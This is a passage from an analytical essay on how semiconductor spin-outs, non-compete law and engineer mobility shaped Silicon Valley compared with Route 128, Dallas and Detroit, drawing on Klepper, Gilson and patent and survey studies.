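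Cheyre, Kowalski and Veloso (2015), in *Spinoffs and the ascension of Silicon Valley*, reached the same conclusion for the same years. The companies that became top producers were disproportionately either spin-outs of leading companies or established transistor makers that had moved into integrated circuits, and location made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for this background. This support is only partly independent, since Kowalski had helped Klepper collect and analyse his data.

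A link between a spin-out's success and its parent company also doesn't prove that founders took know-how with them. Klepper points out that leading companies may have had better employees, who would have done well anywhere. Or working at a leading company may have taught people how to organise and compete at a high level. Either explanation fits the fact that only two spin-outs of lesser parents reached the top 20, and both had founders who had previously worked at a top-20 company.

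### The technique companies started with

The directory listed monolithic circuits as well as hybrid circuits, which combine semiconductor parts with conventional components, and film circuits, which consist of thin layers deposited on a base. Klepper treats the monolithic circuit, which Fairchild had pioneered, as the technological frontier because it eventually dominated the market.

Klepper found that 92 percent of Silicon Valley entrants started out making monolithic circuits, compared with 47 percent of entrants elsewhere. Part of the gap could come from timing, since later entrants everywhere were more likely to choose monolithic circuits, or from what companies had made before. After he controlled for both, the odds that a Silicon Valley entrant started with monolithic circuits were still about 13 times those of an entrant outside the main electronics regions.

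Klepper attributes this to inheritance, as nearly all the Silicon Valley companies descended directly or indirectly from Fairchild. He recognises that newcomers could also have learned the technique from nearby companies, but notes that entrants gained no significant advantage from being in Boston or New York, both large electronics centres, and only a modest one from being in Los Angeles. This argument is weaker than it looks, because companies in Boston and New York did not have Fairchild as a neighbour and so may have had less to learn from the companies around them.

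Klepper couldn't test this directly by comparing spin-outs of monolithic producers with spin-outs of other companies, because nearly all the spin-outs he could trace made monolithic circuits, as did their parents. Instead he cites a companion study with Kowalski and Veloso, which used a finer breakdown of monolithic, hybrid and film circuits. In that study, spin-outs were significantly more likely to make the particular types their parents made. This is the most direct evidence in the registers that strategies pass from parent to spin-out, though Klepper doesn't say how large the effect was.

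The two findings concern different degrees of similarity. "Monolithic" describes how a company builds a circuit, and the category includes memory chips, microprocessors and amplifiers, so two companies in the 92 percent can have no customers in common. The finding about particular types is closer to what people usually mean by strategy, because it concerns what a company sells. But it does not cover prices or customers, and it compares a spin-out only with its parent.

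### Companies that started without it

The precedent implies that companies behind the frontier should have been able to catch up by hiring people who knew the technique. Klepper's data allow a rough check of this. In his data, 294 of the 623 entrants did not make monolithic circuits when they started, and only 13 percent of those, about 38 companies, ever did.

Experience making transistors was the only factor he found that made the change significantly more likely. This makes sense because monolithic circuits used the same planar process, so companies with that experience already had related know-how. Location had no significant effect, and Cheyre and colleagues likewise found no evidence that being in an industry cluster helped companies behind the frontier to catch up.

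This result is awkward for anyone who cites Silicon Valley as proof that know-how spreads freely among rivals, but it has limits. The first is that few Silicon Valley companies were laggards. If 92 percent of the region's 85 entrants started with monolithic circuits, only about seven didn't, which is too few to show whether being there helped laggards. The finding about location mainly reflects companies in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and the rest of the country, where employers may have been better able to keep their engineers.

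The 13 percent is also not a simple failure rate, because companies that entered in the 1980s had only a few years to change before the directory closed, and others may never have wanted to. Klepper found that starting with monolithic circuits made almost no difference to a company's yearly risk of leaving the business, so makers of hybrid and film circuits seem to have had reasonably secure markets. But all 35 companies that reached the top 20 had started with monolithic circuits.

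The registers also suggest that the industry converged on the monolithic circuit mostly because newcomers began with it, while relatively few existing companies switched to match their rivals. The odds that an entrant started with monolithic circuits rose by about 6 percent with each later year of entry. Of the roughly 367 companies that ever made monolithic circuits, about nine in ten were making them when they first appeared in the listings. However, the listings began only in 1965, so any company that had switched earlier, possibly including Motorola and Sprague, would appear to have started with them.

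### Why existing companies stayed different

Holbrook and colleagues compared Sprague, Motorola, Shockley's laboratory and Fairchild, and found that the four behaved and performed very differently in the same young industry, mainly because they had different technological goals and differed in how well they could connect research with manufacturing. Both differences stemmed from where each company had come from and the conditions it faced when it entered the industry. These early influences had lasting effects because companies were limited in how far they could change.

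This fits the low rate of conversion in the registers. A maker of hybrid circuits could hire an engineer who knew the planar process, but it would still have the wrong equipment, the wrong customers and managers with experience in other areas. Sprague and Motorola had trouble with the integrated circuit even after recruiting experienced staff, which also suggests that hiring such people was not enough.

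The registers provide little more evidence about hiring because they record founders and leave out everyone who joined an existing company. In a 1997 study of top managers who moved between semiconductor companies, Warren Boeker found that a company that hired an executive from a competitor became more likely to enter product markets where that competitor was already active.

Of the research on chip companies, Boeker's finding comes closest to the precedent's claim about strategy, because it concerns existing rivals whose products come to overlap after an executive moves from one to the other. But the direction of causation is uncertain. A company that has already decided to enter the memory market has good reason to recruit someone who has run a memory business, and that executive may help carry out the plan without being its source. A company that enters one of a rival's markets may also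 still differ from the rival in everything else it does.

### Founders who left because they disagreed

It would be hard to explain why so many founders left if their spin-outs simply copied the parent companies. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) sorts the existing explanations into three groups. In the first, an employee makes a valuable discovery and hides it from the employer, fearing that the employer won't reward it properly. In the second, everyone in the company knows about the discovery, but it is worth less to the parent than to a new company, perhaps because it would take sales from the parent's existing products. In the third, employees learn how to compete from a successful employer and then use the lessons themselves, which is close to Klepper's account of inheritance.

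Klepper and Thompson thought that all three missed the role of disagreements among senior people about technology or management. Founders in the car, semiconductor and laser industries had often described leaving after they lost such an argument.

Disagreement of this kind is hard to model. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005), which presents an earlier version of the theory, notes that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other". If two managers trust each other's evidence, they should pool it and arrive at the same view. The 2009 model makes disagreement possible by assuming that managers can misjudge one another's ideas.

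Spin-outs can arise from disagreement about a company's direction. People who think alike start a company, then receive different evidence about where it should go next. Discussion brings their views closer together, but in some companies the decision makers are poor at evaluating employees' proposals and give good ideas too little weight. An employee with such an idea remains convinced of it, and leaves to found a spin-out if people outside the company can judge the idea better and it is worth more than the cost of starting a business.

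In this account the founder leaves precisely because the parent won't follow the founder's plan. The new company must therefore differ from its parent in at least one important respect. Klepper gives several examples from the leading Silicon Valley spin-outs:

| Spin-out | Parent | What the founders wanted to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Amelco and Signetics | Fairchild | Integrated circuits, which at first performed worse than circuits made from separate parts and might have taken business from Fairchild's customers |
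| Intel | Fairchild | MOS products, in which Fairchild led the research but had failed to develop products |
| LSI Logic | Fairchild | Chips designed for one particular application, a market Fairchild had entered and then given up |
| Linear Technology | National | Analog chips, used for amplification and other non-digital tasks, which the founder felt National treated only as a way into better businesses |
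| Cypress | AMD | CMOS, a form of MOS that was very slow at first but used little power |

These examples support the theory, but Klepper chose them because the companies became leaders. They come from historical accounts and the founders' own testimony. Successful founders have every reason to remember that their old employer failed to see the opportunity. Founders who left over a bad idea that the parent was right to reject are less likely to appear in such accounts. The table shows what successful founders disagreed about, but not how often disagreement led to a spin-out.

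A 1986 study by Brittain and Freeman, cited by Klepper, avoids some of these problems because it used an early version of the SEMI tree instead of only the leading companies. It found that spin-outs were more likely after a company outside the industry bought the parent or the parent appointed a chief executive from outside. Both events bring in decision makers who may find it harder to judge employees' ideas, as the theory requires. They may also simply make employees unhappy, as Hogan's arrival did at Fairchild.

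Some founders left over pay or control and had no objection to the parent's products. Intersil's founder left Union Carbide after it refused him stock options, and Fairchild's small option grants helped persuade Sporck to leave for National. A founder with such a grievance has less reason to do something different. AMD, which set out to improve on circuits already on the market, may be an example.

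### What spin-outs kept and what they changed

The registers suggest that spin-outs tended to make the same kinds of products as their parents, but according to the case histories, founders left to make products their parents had rejected. This apparent conflict arises partly because the registers cover spin-outs in general, while the stories of rejected ideas come from a few of the most successful.

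The conflict also shrinks when we consider what the parents had rejected. Fairchild knew MOS before Intel took it up, and it had tried the market for application-specific chips before its former chief executive founded LSI Logic to pursue it. In both cases, Fairchild had either chosen not to use the technology or used it badly. The founders could take the know-how with them while rejecting Fairchild's plans for it.

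Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, extend the theory to founders who want to continue work that the parent is about to abandon. Fairchild's origin fits this version, because its parent changed strategy and its founders went back to the silicon transistors that Shockley had originally meant to develop.

Klepper concluded that inheritance could not fully explain the spin-outs' success, and that they must have done some things differently from their parents. If they had only copied Fairchild, they should mainly have taken sales from it. Yet in 1980 Signetics, National, Intel and AMD together had 32 percent of the market, far more than Fairchild's peak of 13 percent. Klepper admitted that his model did not explain what the spin-outs did differently or why it worked.

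The registers and case studies suggest that spin-outs resembled their parents from the start, mostly in technical approach and, to an unknown extent, in the types of circuit they made. Apart from Boeker's finding on product markets, there is little evidence that existing companies became more alike because people moved between them. Spin-outs that took know-how from a leading company often became competitors with different plans. They could shorten that company's technical lead while widening the range of strategies in the industry.

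## Silicon Valley compared with Route 128: culture, law and ancestry

Klepper found that Silicon Valley chip companies produced spin-outs more often than companies elsewhere, but he did not establish why. Most explanations start by comparing Silicon Valley with Route 128, because both districts grew up around strong universities and Route 128 then fell behind. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley was about 15 percent ahead, and over the next fifteen years it added three times as many jobs as Route 128 did.

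### Open networks and self-contained companies

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) is the best-known account of this reversal. As Gilson summarises it, Silicon Valley engineers moved between companies, founded new ones, sold to former employers and bought from former employees. They formed friendships and working relationships across company lines. A company could buy parts and services from specialised neighbours, so it didn't need to be good at every stage of production, and a founder needed less money to start. Know-how spread with each move, and when one product matured, companies in the district were ready to make the next.

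Route 128 companies did more of the work themselves than Silicon Valley companies did. Engineers expected to rise within one company, and Saxenian wrote that leaving a large company for a start-up was "virtually unheard of". What a company learned therefore tended to stay inside it.

Engineers do seem to have changed jobs more often in Silicon Valley than around Route 128. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut, whose research Gilson cites, found that semiconductor engineers who held patents moved between jobs within their region eight times as often in Silicon Valley. In 1981 venture capitalists financed 37 start-ups in Silicon Valley and 17 in the whole of Massachusetts.

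Saxenian traced the difference to culture. Silicon Valley had no older industrial society to overcome, whereas New England valued stability and loyalty to the company. But New England engineers did start companies when they left university laboratories. Scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory started more than 50, including the computer maker DEC, and those from its Instrumentation Laboratory started another 55. A general dislike of risk can't easily explain why people left laboratories to start companies but seldom left established companies to do the same.

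### Gilson's reply: the law came first

Gilson accepts Saxenian's description of the two districts but not her explanation. He argues that a successful district's culture will nearly always suit the way its companies work, so the match can't show which came first. He thinks the law came first. California would not enforce non-competes, while Massachusetts generally would if their length and geographical reach were reasonable. This would also explain the laboratory spin-outs, because non-profit laboratories are unlikely to have asked their scientists to sign non-competes. Gilson infers this last point and has no contracts to support it.

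His strongest evidence for the order of events comes from Saxenian's own history. Silicon Valley employers at first sued over departures, and accepted them only when the lawsuits failed. Engineers learned that they could leave, employers adapted by relying more on outside suppliers, and in time suing a former employee began to hurt recruitment. In 1997 the database company Informix sued eleven programmers who had left for its competitor Oracle. Oracle responded with newspaper advertisements and billboards advising Informix to hire programmers instead of lawyers.

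The early chip lawsuits fit this sequence only loosely. Fairchild sued Rheem over a stolen manual, and Rheem ended up paying. The case shows that California employers could still cause trouble for a spin-out when they had evidence of theft, but it doesn't show how they would have behaved if they could have enforced non-competes.

### Why employers would not free their engineers voluntarily

Gilson argues that employers will restrict their engineers' movement where the law lets them, even if free movement benefits every company in the district. They face a collective-action problem, in which each party does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off. An employer that restrains its engineers keeps its know-how and can still hire from competitors that don't restrain theirs. Each employer is therefore better off restraining its staff whatever the others do, so they all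 do it and know-how stops moving.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a district has ten companies. Each company that lets its engineers leave freely loses 5 units of profit, and each of the other nine gains 1. If all ten do this, each gains 9 and loses 5, and ends up 4 ahead. If none does, they all stay at 0. But a company that restrains its engineers while the other nine do not keeps the full 9, and a company that lets its engineers leave while the other nine restrain theirs loses 5. In both cases a company is 5 better off restraining its engineers, even though all ten would do better if none did so than if all did.

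A ban on non-competes takes away the tempting option of using them. The companies don't have to agree to give them up or trust one another to do so, and may not realise that they benefit. Each company learns independently that it can't stop its engineers from leaving, and adjusts.

The companies benefit only if each gains more than it loses. If each of the other nine gained only 0.5, ten companies whose engineers were free to leave would each gain 4.5 and lose 5, and the ban would make them all poorer. Weaker control over know-how may also discourage companies from developing it. Gilson treats the balance as an empirical question and offers one indirect test. A company that thought it lost more than it gained from California's rule could have moved its research to a state that enforced non-competes. Companies did move assembly work out of Silicon Valley, but apparently not research. In 1998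 the Swiss drug company Novartis chose La Jolla, in southern California, for a new $250 million genetics institute.

This test is suggestive at best, because companies may have stayed in spite of the rule. Novartis was building next to a research institute with which it already had a $200 million agreement, and a chip company that left Silicon Valley would have lost access to the engineers it wanted to hire.

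Gilson also doubts that every industry would benefit equally. He borrows a distinction from the patent scholars Robert Merges and Richard Nelson between stand-alone inventions, such as the ballpoint pen, and cumulative technologies, such as computers, in which each advance builds on earlier ones. Letting know-how spread is more valuable for cumulative technologies because other companies can build on it.

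One of his assumptions weakens the precedent. He says non-competes work because they typically last one or two years, and by then know-how in a fast-moving industry has lost most of its competitive value. But if know-how ages that quickly, an advantage based on any single technique will be brief even if nobody changes jobs. Hiring might shorten it from two years to one, but the pace of the technology would already have limited it to two.

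### An accident of 1872

California adopted its ban as part of a civil code it badly needed, not to help industry. David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer who campaigned to replace judge-made law with written codes, had included the ban in a civil code he proposed for New York in 1865. New York never enacted it. California had inherited a confusing mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law, so it adopted Field's code in 1872 and kept the ban word for word.

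Neither Field nor California's commissioners seem to have been thinking about employees. Field complained in his note that courts had become too tolerant of contracts in restraint of trade, but both his examples involved the sale of a business, one a Hudson River steamboat and the other an English law practice. The California cases that the commissioners added didn't concern employees either. In Massachusetts, by contrast, a court had upheld an employee's non-compete in 1869.

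These origins strengthen Gilson's case. When a successful industry has lobbied for a law, it is hard to tell which caused the other. This rule predates the chip industry by eighty years, so the industry's success cannot have caused it. Other differences between California and Massachusetts could still have contributed to that success.

### What California employers could and could not do

The rule is now section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code. It voids any contract to the extent that it leaves a person "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". People who sell a business or leave a partnership may still promise not to compete. Courts have read the ban broadly for ordinary employees. In 1965 the state's supreme court struck down a retirement plan that stopped paying former employees who went into competition. California courts have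 also refused to let employers avoid the ban by writing another state's law into the contract.

Employers may still make employees sign confidentiality agreements and may sue over trade secrets. To win, a company must show that the information was valuable because others didn't generally know it, that the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone misappropriated it. Employees remain free to use their general skill and knowledge of the industry. Trade secrets are hard to distinguish from this general knowledge, which makes such cases slow, expensive and uncertain, as Motorola found when it sued Fairchild.

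The law on inventions gives employers little more protection. An idea belongs to the employee until its "conception", the point at which the complete invention exists in the inventor's mind and some objective record confirms it. An engineer who writes nothing down until after resigning can therefore take an incomplete idea to a new company.

According to Gilson, trade secret law was about as weak in Massachusetts as in California, so it can't explain why the districts differed. But Massachusetts employers could also use non-competes, which required them to show only where a former employee had gone to work, not that the person had disclosed anything. Employers won eight of ten Massachusetts rulings between February 1994 and July 1996 on requests for a preliminary injunction, an early court order to stop competing.

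Those ten rulings are a small sample of disputes that employers chose to take to court, and they date from about twenty years after Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128. The argument depends on how many Route 128 engineers in the 1960s and 1970s had signed non-competes and how many stayed in their jobs because of them, and Gilson provides no evidence of either.

Alan Hyde, another legal scholar, thinks the important difference was in trade secrets after all. Several California judges had remarked in passing that a non-compete might be valid if an employer needed it to protect a trade secret. If so, Hyde argued, the state's ban on non-competes took little away from employers, and engineers moved freely because trade secret law had lost its force in Silicon Valley. He reported that local lawyers advising start-up investors defined trade secrets more narrowly than the courts did. The lawyers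 expected the founders' former employer not to sue, since suing would damage its reputation with engineers.

Gilson objects that Hyde cites no cases of California judges weakening trade secret protection, and that the state's statute is in one respect stricter than the national model. Gilson found no case in which a California court had enforced a non-compete to protect a trade secret. He also argues that a lawsuit only hurts a company's reputation if job changes are already normal, so Hyde presupposes the culture he is trying to explain. This last objection is the most convincing, but Hyde's evidence suggests that, once the culture existed, it protected engineers more than the written law required.

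One case shows that people in the industry took the difference between the states seriously. In 1990 a manager named Sickles left Ferrofluidics, a New England company that made seals for chip-manufacturing equipment, to start a competitor. He had signed a non-compete, and his advisers told him that California would be the safest place to set up. After he moved there, each side raced to get a ruling from a court in its own state. Ferrofluidics got its ruling first, from a federal court in New Hampshire, which barred him from competing for three years.

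### The law since 1999

When Gilson wrote, he saw the doctrine of inevitable disclosure as the main threat to California's rule. Under this doctrine, a court can stop someone from taking a job with a competitor, even without a non-compete, because they could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. In the leading case, PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), PepsiCo's manager of California sports drinks had accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made the competing drink Gatorade. A federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept him out of the job for six months.

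The inevitable disclosure doctrine especially threatens the movement of tacit knowledge. An engineer who has learned that a method doesn't work can't forget it, and will save a new employer the time of trying it. Fairchild's founders left Shockley with this kind of knowledge, because they had watched his new way of growing crystals fail. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock in 2002, reasoning that it would impose a non-compete after the fact on an employee who had never agreed to one.

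The state's supreme court strengthened the ban in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). An accountant's contract had barred him from working for certain clients for 18 months after leaving the firm. His former employer argued that section 16600 allowed narrow restrictions of this kind, as some federal judges had held. The court disagreed, but it did not decide whether the law made an exception for trade secrets.

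Two further statutes took effect in January 2024. One makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete in an employment contract, and required employers to notify affected employees by 14 February that year that such terms no longer applied. The other makes these terms unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. It targets cases like Sickles's, although courts in other states may not accept that California law governs a contract signed elsewhere.

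Not all other states have followed. Since 2018 Massachusetts has limited most employee non-competes to one year but still enforces them. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the national competition and consumer-protection agency, issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. An engineer's freedom to join a competitor therefore still depends largely on state law.

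### What two regions can show

Silicon Valley and Route 128 both had leading universities and military customers, and if Gilson is right they had similar trade secret law, so none of these can explain the difference between them by itself. But the comparison can't separate the effect of non-competes from the effects of culture, products or the particular companies in each region, because all of these differed at once. To separate their effects, researchers would need to look at places where one of these possible causes is present without the others.

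The most obvious alternative explanation is that the two districts specialised in products with different prospects, as Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg argued in 1999. Route 128's great success was the minicomputer, which was smaller than a mainframe and cheap enough for a department or laboratory to buy. Silicon Valley made chips, which went into an ever wider range of goods and eventually into the personal computers that displaced the minicomputer. On this view, Route 128 declined because its main product did, and its engineers' careers had little effect.

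Employment figures from Saxenian, which Gilson reproduces, allow a comparison of the two districts within roughly the same industry:

| Year | Semiconductor and component jobs, Route 128 | Semiconductor and component jobs, Silicon Valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 27,500 | 10,000 |
| 1970 | 19,500 | 28,500 |
| 1980 | 19,000 | 64,000 |

Route 128 thus began with the larger workforce in the industry that made Silicon Valley rich, so the minicomputer can't be the whole explanation. Kenney and von Burg's argument may still apply within the semiconductor industry. Two of the Boston area's early semiconductor producers, Raytheon and Sylvania, were makers of vacuum tubes, the older devices that transistors replaced. A third, Transitron, had 12 percent of the American semiconductor market in 1957 but only 3 percent by 1963, according to Klepper's figures. The Boston area had no successful producer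 of integrated circuits on Fairchild's scale from which other companies could spin out.

Seventy-nine Boston companies entered the integrated-circuit business between 1965 and 1987, almost as many as the 85 in Silicon Valley. Klepper estimated that the Boston companies' yearly risk of leaving the business was 28 percent lower than that of companies outside the main electronics regions, the same advantage Silicon Valley companies had before he took account of their parents. Boston lacked large chip companies and companies that produced many spin-outs, but its record of entry and survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that closed companies and long careers made businesses around Route 128 generally weak.

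Section 16600 also applies in Los Angeles, so the law alone can't explain differences between that region and Silicon Valley. Los Angeles had 102 entrants, more than Silicon Valley, but Klepper found that they survived no longer and reached the top 20 in sales no more often than companies outside the main regions. His data are less useful for judging whether Los Angeles companies produced spin-outs, because he counted only companies that sold chips to others as parents. The best-known local producers, Hughes and TRW, appear in his sources as making chips mainly for themselves.

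The Dakota Territory copied California's code in 1877, and Montana followed in 1895, but neither became a centre of high technology. Gilson argued that universities and other circumstances start a district, and that the law matters later, when the district needs new products to replace its first ones, so he did not claim that a ban was enough. Los Angeles and the western states are consistent with this argument, but they also show that much depends on other causes.

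### Why Dallas did not become Silicon Valley

Dallas is a problem for Klepper's theory. If good companies produce good spin-outs that stay nearby, successful chip companies should have grown up around Texas Instruments. It pioneered the silicon transistor, shares the credit for inventing the integrated circuit, and consistently had a larger market share than Fairchild (20 percent to Fairchild's 9 percent in 1975). Klepper also found that companies with larger market shares were generally more likely to produce spin-outs.

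Yet among spin-outs that grew large enough to appear on ICE's sales lists, he traced only three to Texas Instruments, compared with 14 to Fairchild. Dallas fell short more in the number of its spin-outs than in their quality. Two of the three from Texas Instruments reached the top 20, as did both spin-outs of Mostek, another Dallas company.

Klepper, citing Gilson, mentions California's ban on non-competes as one possible reason. The Dallas case fits this legal explanation, because Texas generally enforced reasonable non-competes in the years when the two districts diverged. The Texas supreme court turned against some of them in 1987, but the legislature restored the older approach two years later.

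The Texas Instruments case also fits Klepper's preferred explanation, that people left Fairchild to pursue ideas it had rejected under outside owners who knew little about semiconductors. If Texas Instruments was better at judging its engineers' proposals, they had less reason to leave. Comparing one company in Texas with one in California can't settle whether engineers stayed in Dallas because contracts held them or because they were content. This matters for the precedent because, if they were content, changing the law would have released few of them.

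### Detroit, and Michigan's ban

Klepper looked for the same pattern in the American car industry, which 725 companies entered between 1895 and 1966. None of the first 69 was within 100 miles of Detroit. In 1901 an engine maker there, Olds Motor Works, started producing cars and became the industry's first great company. It had seven spin-outs, three of which became leading producers. By 1910 seven of the ten largest car makers were in the Detroit area, and the area's companies had 65 percent of the market.

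As in Silicon Valley, much of the growth came through spin-outs. They made up 48 percent of entrants in the Detroit area and 15 percent elsewhere. Of the 54 spin-outs around Detroit, 49 had a local parent company.

The car industry also provides a better test than chips of whether a successful district helps all the companies in it, because Klepper could trace the background of every entrant. Detroit companies had a 32 percent lower yearly risk of leaving the industry than companies elsewhere. But when he separated them by origin, only the spin-outs had this advantage, mainly those that had leading parents and started out large. Carriage makers and newcomers that began making cars in Detroit lasted no longer than similar companies elsewhere.

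This result counts against explanations based on open networks, in which know-how passes to anyone nearby. Klepper acknowledges that Detroit's companies may have learned from one another but lost the benefit to higher wages and prices. He doubts this because those costs should have hurt the spin-outs too.

Klepper's theory predicts that equally good companies should produce spin-outs at the same rate wherever they are, and this prediction fails in both industries. After he controlled for market leadership, age and takeovers, a Detroit company was still about 2.8 times as likely as one elsewhere to produce a spin-out in a given year. The comparable figure for Silicon Valley without Fairchild was 2.3. Klepper lists non-compete law among the possible reasons for the excess, but he doesn't mention that Michigan also had a law making non-competes void, passed in 1905 and in force until the state's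 1985 reform.

The two clusters whose spin-out rates Klepper could not explain by ancestry were thus both in states that refused to enforce non-competes. This supports Gilson's argument, all the more because the evidence comes from an industry and a century he wasn't trying to explain.

Olds, Cadillac, Ford, Buick and Reo all started before Michigan banned non-competes in 1905, so the ban can't explain how Detroit's car industry began unless the state's courts were already hostile to such agreements. Another ten companies that became leading producers entered in the Detroit area between 1906 and 1915. This order fits Gilson's theory that other causes start a district and the law helps to sustain it. But the later group also had several successful companies to spin out of, which the earlier group lacked. Comparing Detroit's spin-out rate before and after 1905 would help to separate the effect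 of the law from the effect of these parent companies, but Klepper estimated a single rate for 1899 to 1924.

Massachusetts, which enforced non-competes throughout, had 55 car makers but only four spin-outs. The law could explain the low number, but so could ancestry, because the state's early producers soon fell behind and left few strong parent firms.

Detroit's later history gives less support to the claim that free movement of employees keeps leaders from pulling away. The number of American car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to nine by 1941. Ford alone made 56 percent of the country's cars in 1915 and 44 percent in 1925. Market share is not the same as a technical lead, and most of the companies that disappeared were outside Michigan. Even so, hardly any companies entered the industry after 1922, although the leaders were in Michigan, where their engineers could legally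 leave and compete with them.

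## Statistical studies of job changes, patents and non-compete reforms

Economists have used employment surveys, patents and changes in state law to separate the effect of California's non-compete law from everything else that set Silicon Valley apart, and to trace whether know-how moved with people. The studies closest to Silicon Valley mostly provide the weakest evidence of cause and effect. Studies that follow a change in the law provide stronger evidence, but those changes took place mainly in other states and affected many industries besides chips.

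### Monthly job changes in the computer industry

For years nobody could measure how often people changed employers within a single industry and district. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2003), in *Job Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used a change in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. From January 1994, interviewers asked people who had been working a month earlier whether they still had the same employer, and read out the employer's name to make sure.

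The sample consisted of men with at least four years of college living in twenty metropolitan areas with large information-technology clusters. Between 1994 and 2001, it included 2,972 men in the computer industry, which the study defined to include chips and other electronics. In an average month, 1.95 percent of them changed employers. Living in the San Jose area, which represented Silicon Valley, raised the rate by 1.2 percentage points. At a steady monthly rate of 1.8 percent, about 20 percent of people would change employers at least once in a year, compared with about 31 percent at a monthly rate of 3 percent.

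The pattern did not extend to other industries. People in those industries changed employers somewhat more often on average (2.44 percent a month), but San Jose's rate was about the same as elsewhere, and the rates in Los Angeles and San Diego seemed lower. A general Californian willingness to change jobs is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But California's ban on non-competes covers every industry, so the ban alone can't have been enough to make people change jobs more often.

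Fallick and colleagues expected this difference between industries. In their model, computer makers buy a component from whichever supplier designed the best one. Nobody knows in advance which design will work, so the value of each is a random draw between 0 and γ, the most the technology allows. A company that designs its own component gets one draw, worth γ/2 on average. When S suppliers compete, the best of their designs is worth γS/(S + 1) on average. If γ is 100, the in-house component is worth 50 on average, the best of four suppliers' designs 80, and the best of nine 90.

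Each supplier in the model has to hire an experienced engineer from a computer maker, so a district with many suppliers also has many job changes. If the technology has little room to improve (γ is small), extra suppliers don't earn back their costs and no such district forms.

In the model, all the computer makers in the district also end up buying the same winning component, which makes it worth less to each of them. Hiring spreads know-how to the suppliers, and ordinary sales then spread the component to competing computer makers. The model assumes both steps, and a survey of job changes can't test either.

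The survey's evidence about the law is mixed. When Fallick and colleagues counted every move by someone in the computer industry, they found high rates well beyond Silicon Valley. San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego all had rates about 1.5 points above those of clusters outside California, although San Francisco and Orange County showed no clear difference. However, a non-compete restrains moves to competitors, and fewer than half of these moves stayed within the industry. When the economists counted only moves within the industry, San Jose's rate was still high and San Francisco's appeared to be too, but the effect in southern California almost disappeared. They concluded that these results did not support Gilson's legal explanation.

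They also cautioned that some moves between close competitors in Southern California may have been counted as moves out of the industry, because the computer clusters there overlap with instrument making, which official statistics treat as a separate industry. This is plausible, but the measure that best matches what a non-compete forbids is the one that showed no clear effect across the state.

The results for Massachusetts also fit the legal explanation poorly. The monthly rate of all job changes was 1.2 percentage points higher in California than in the other clusters, and 0.8 points higher in Massachusetts. For moves within the industry, the differences were 0.6 and 0.5 points. The Massachusetts estimates were so imprecise that the true difference could have been zero or as large as California's. The survey data are therefore not enough to confirm that computer engineers changed jobs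 more often in California than in Massachusetts, the state with which it is usually contrasted.

The San Jose area's high rate probably rests on only about thirty job changes, because 342 of the men lived there and they supplied roughly 1,100 monthly observations. The survey also did not record what people took with them. Fallick and colleagues point out that start-ups may have higher employee turnover than other companies. A district full of start-ups would then have more job changes, but not necessarily more know-how passing between companies.

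### Patents as a record of moves and know-how

Patents cover a longer period and contain some evidence about the knowledge itself. Each patent lists its inventors and usually the company that owns it. If an inventor's next patent belongs to a different company, the inventor has probably changed employers. A patent also cites earlier patents on related inventions, and researchers often treat a citation as a sign that knowledge passed from the earlier inventor to the later one.

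Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used data on both job changes and patents in a 1999 study of the chip industry. They followed 438 people who held major semiconductor patents and found that job moves within a region were much more common in Silicon Valley than elsewhere. Patents that cited important Silicon Valley semiconductor inventions were also especially likely to come from the same region, which Almeida and Kogut linked to engineers moving between companies there.

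Their study fits the precedent better than the survey does, because it links engineers' job changes to a measure of knowledge in the semiconductor industry. It is weaker evidence that the job changes caused the knowledge to spread. In a region where many companies work on the same problems, engineers will have more jobs to move to and companies will have more reason to cite one another's patents, even if the engineers who move bring no useful knowledge with them.

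Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso (2015), in *Spinoffs and the mobility of U.S. merchant semiconductor inventors*, asked why inventors in Silicon Valley changed employers so often. They combined patent records with information on the origins of the larger chip producers. They argue that much of the region's extra mobility came from new spin-outs hiring inventors from established companies. Spin-outs had this effect even before the industry was concentrated in Silicon Valley, and also in places that had neither a cluster nor a ban on non-competes. Clusters and bans on non-competes may still have affected how many spin-outs appeared.

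If Cheyre and colleagues are right, new companies also caused much of the movement, which partly reverses the usual account that free movement leads to new companies. Most of Silicon Valley's extra mobility came from inventors leaving established companies for recent entrants, so the new companies got most of the benefit. A leader could lose people to spin-outs while its established competitors gained few of them. This agrees with the evidence from Klepper's registers that companies behind the frontier seldom caught up, and it makes high mobility poor evidence that know-how circulated evenly among rivals. The study traced origins only for producers with larger sales, so it may have missed what happened at small start-ups.

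Patent citations are a poor record of how know-how spreads. Lawyers and examiners also add citations, so the later inventor may never have read the earlier patent. An inventor who did read it may have learned everything from the document, without meeting anyone who had worked on the invention. Patents were also unlikely to contain the furnace skills on which yields depended, so a company could hire a competitor's furnace engineers and raise its yield without ever citing the competitor.

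The threat of a lawsuit makes citations even harder to interpret. Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied whether a company's reputation for suing over its patents affects how much knowledge leaks through departing inventors. If inventors leave a company known for suing and their new employers cite its patents less than expected, the new employers may be avoiding its technology. They may also be using what the inventors know in ways that are harder to trace, for example by keeping a process secret instead of patenting an improvement to it. Lawsuits would protect the company's lead if the new employers were avoiding its technology, but would only hide how that lead was lost if they were using the inventors' knowledge.

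### Michigan's accidental reform

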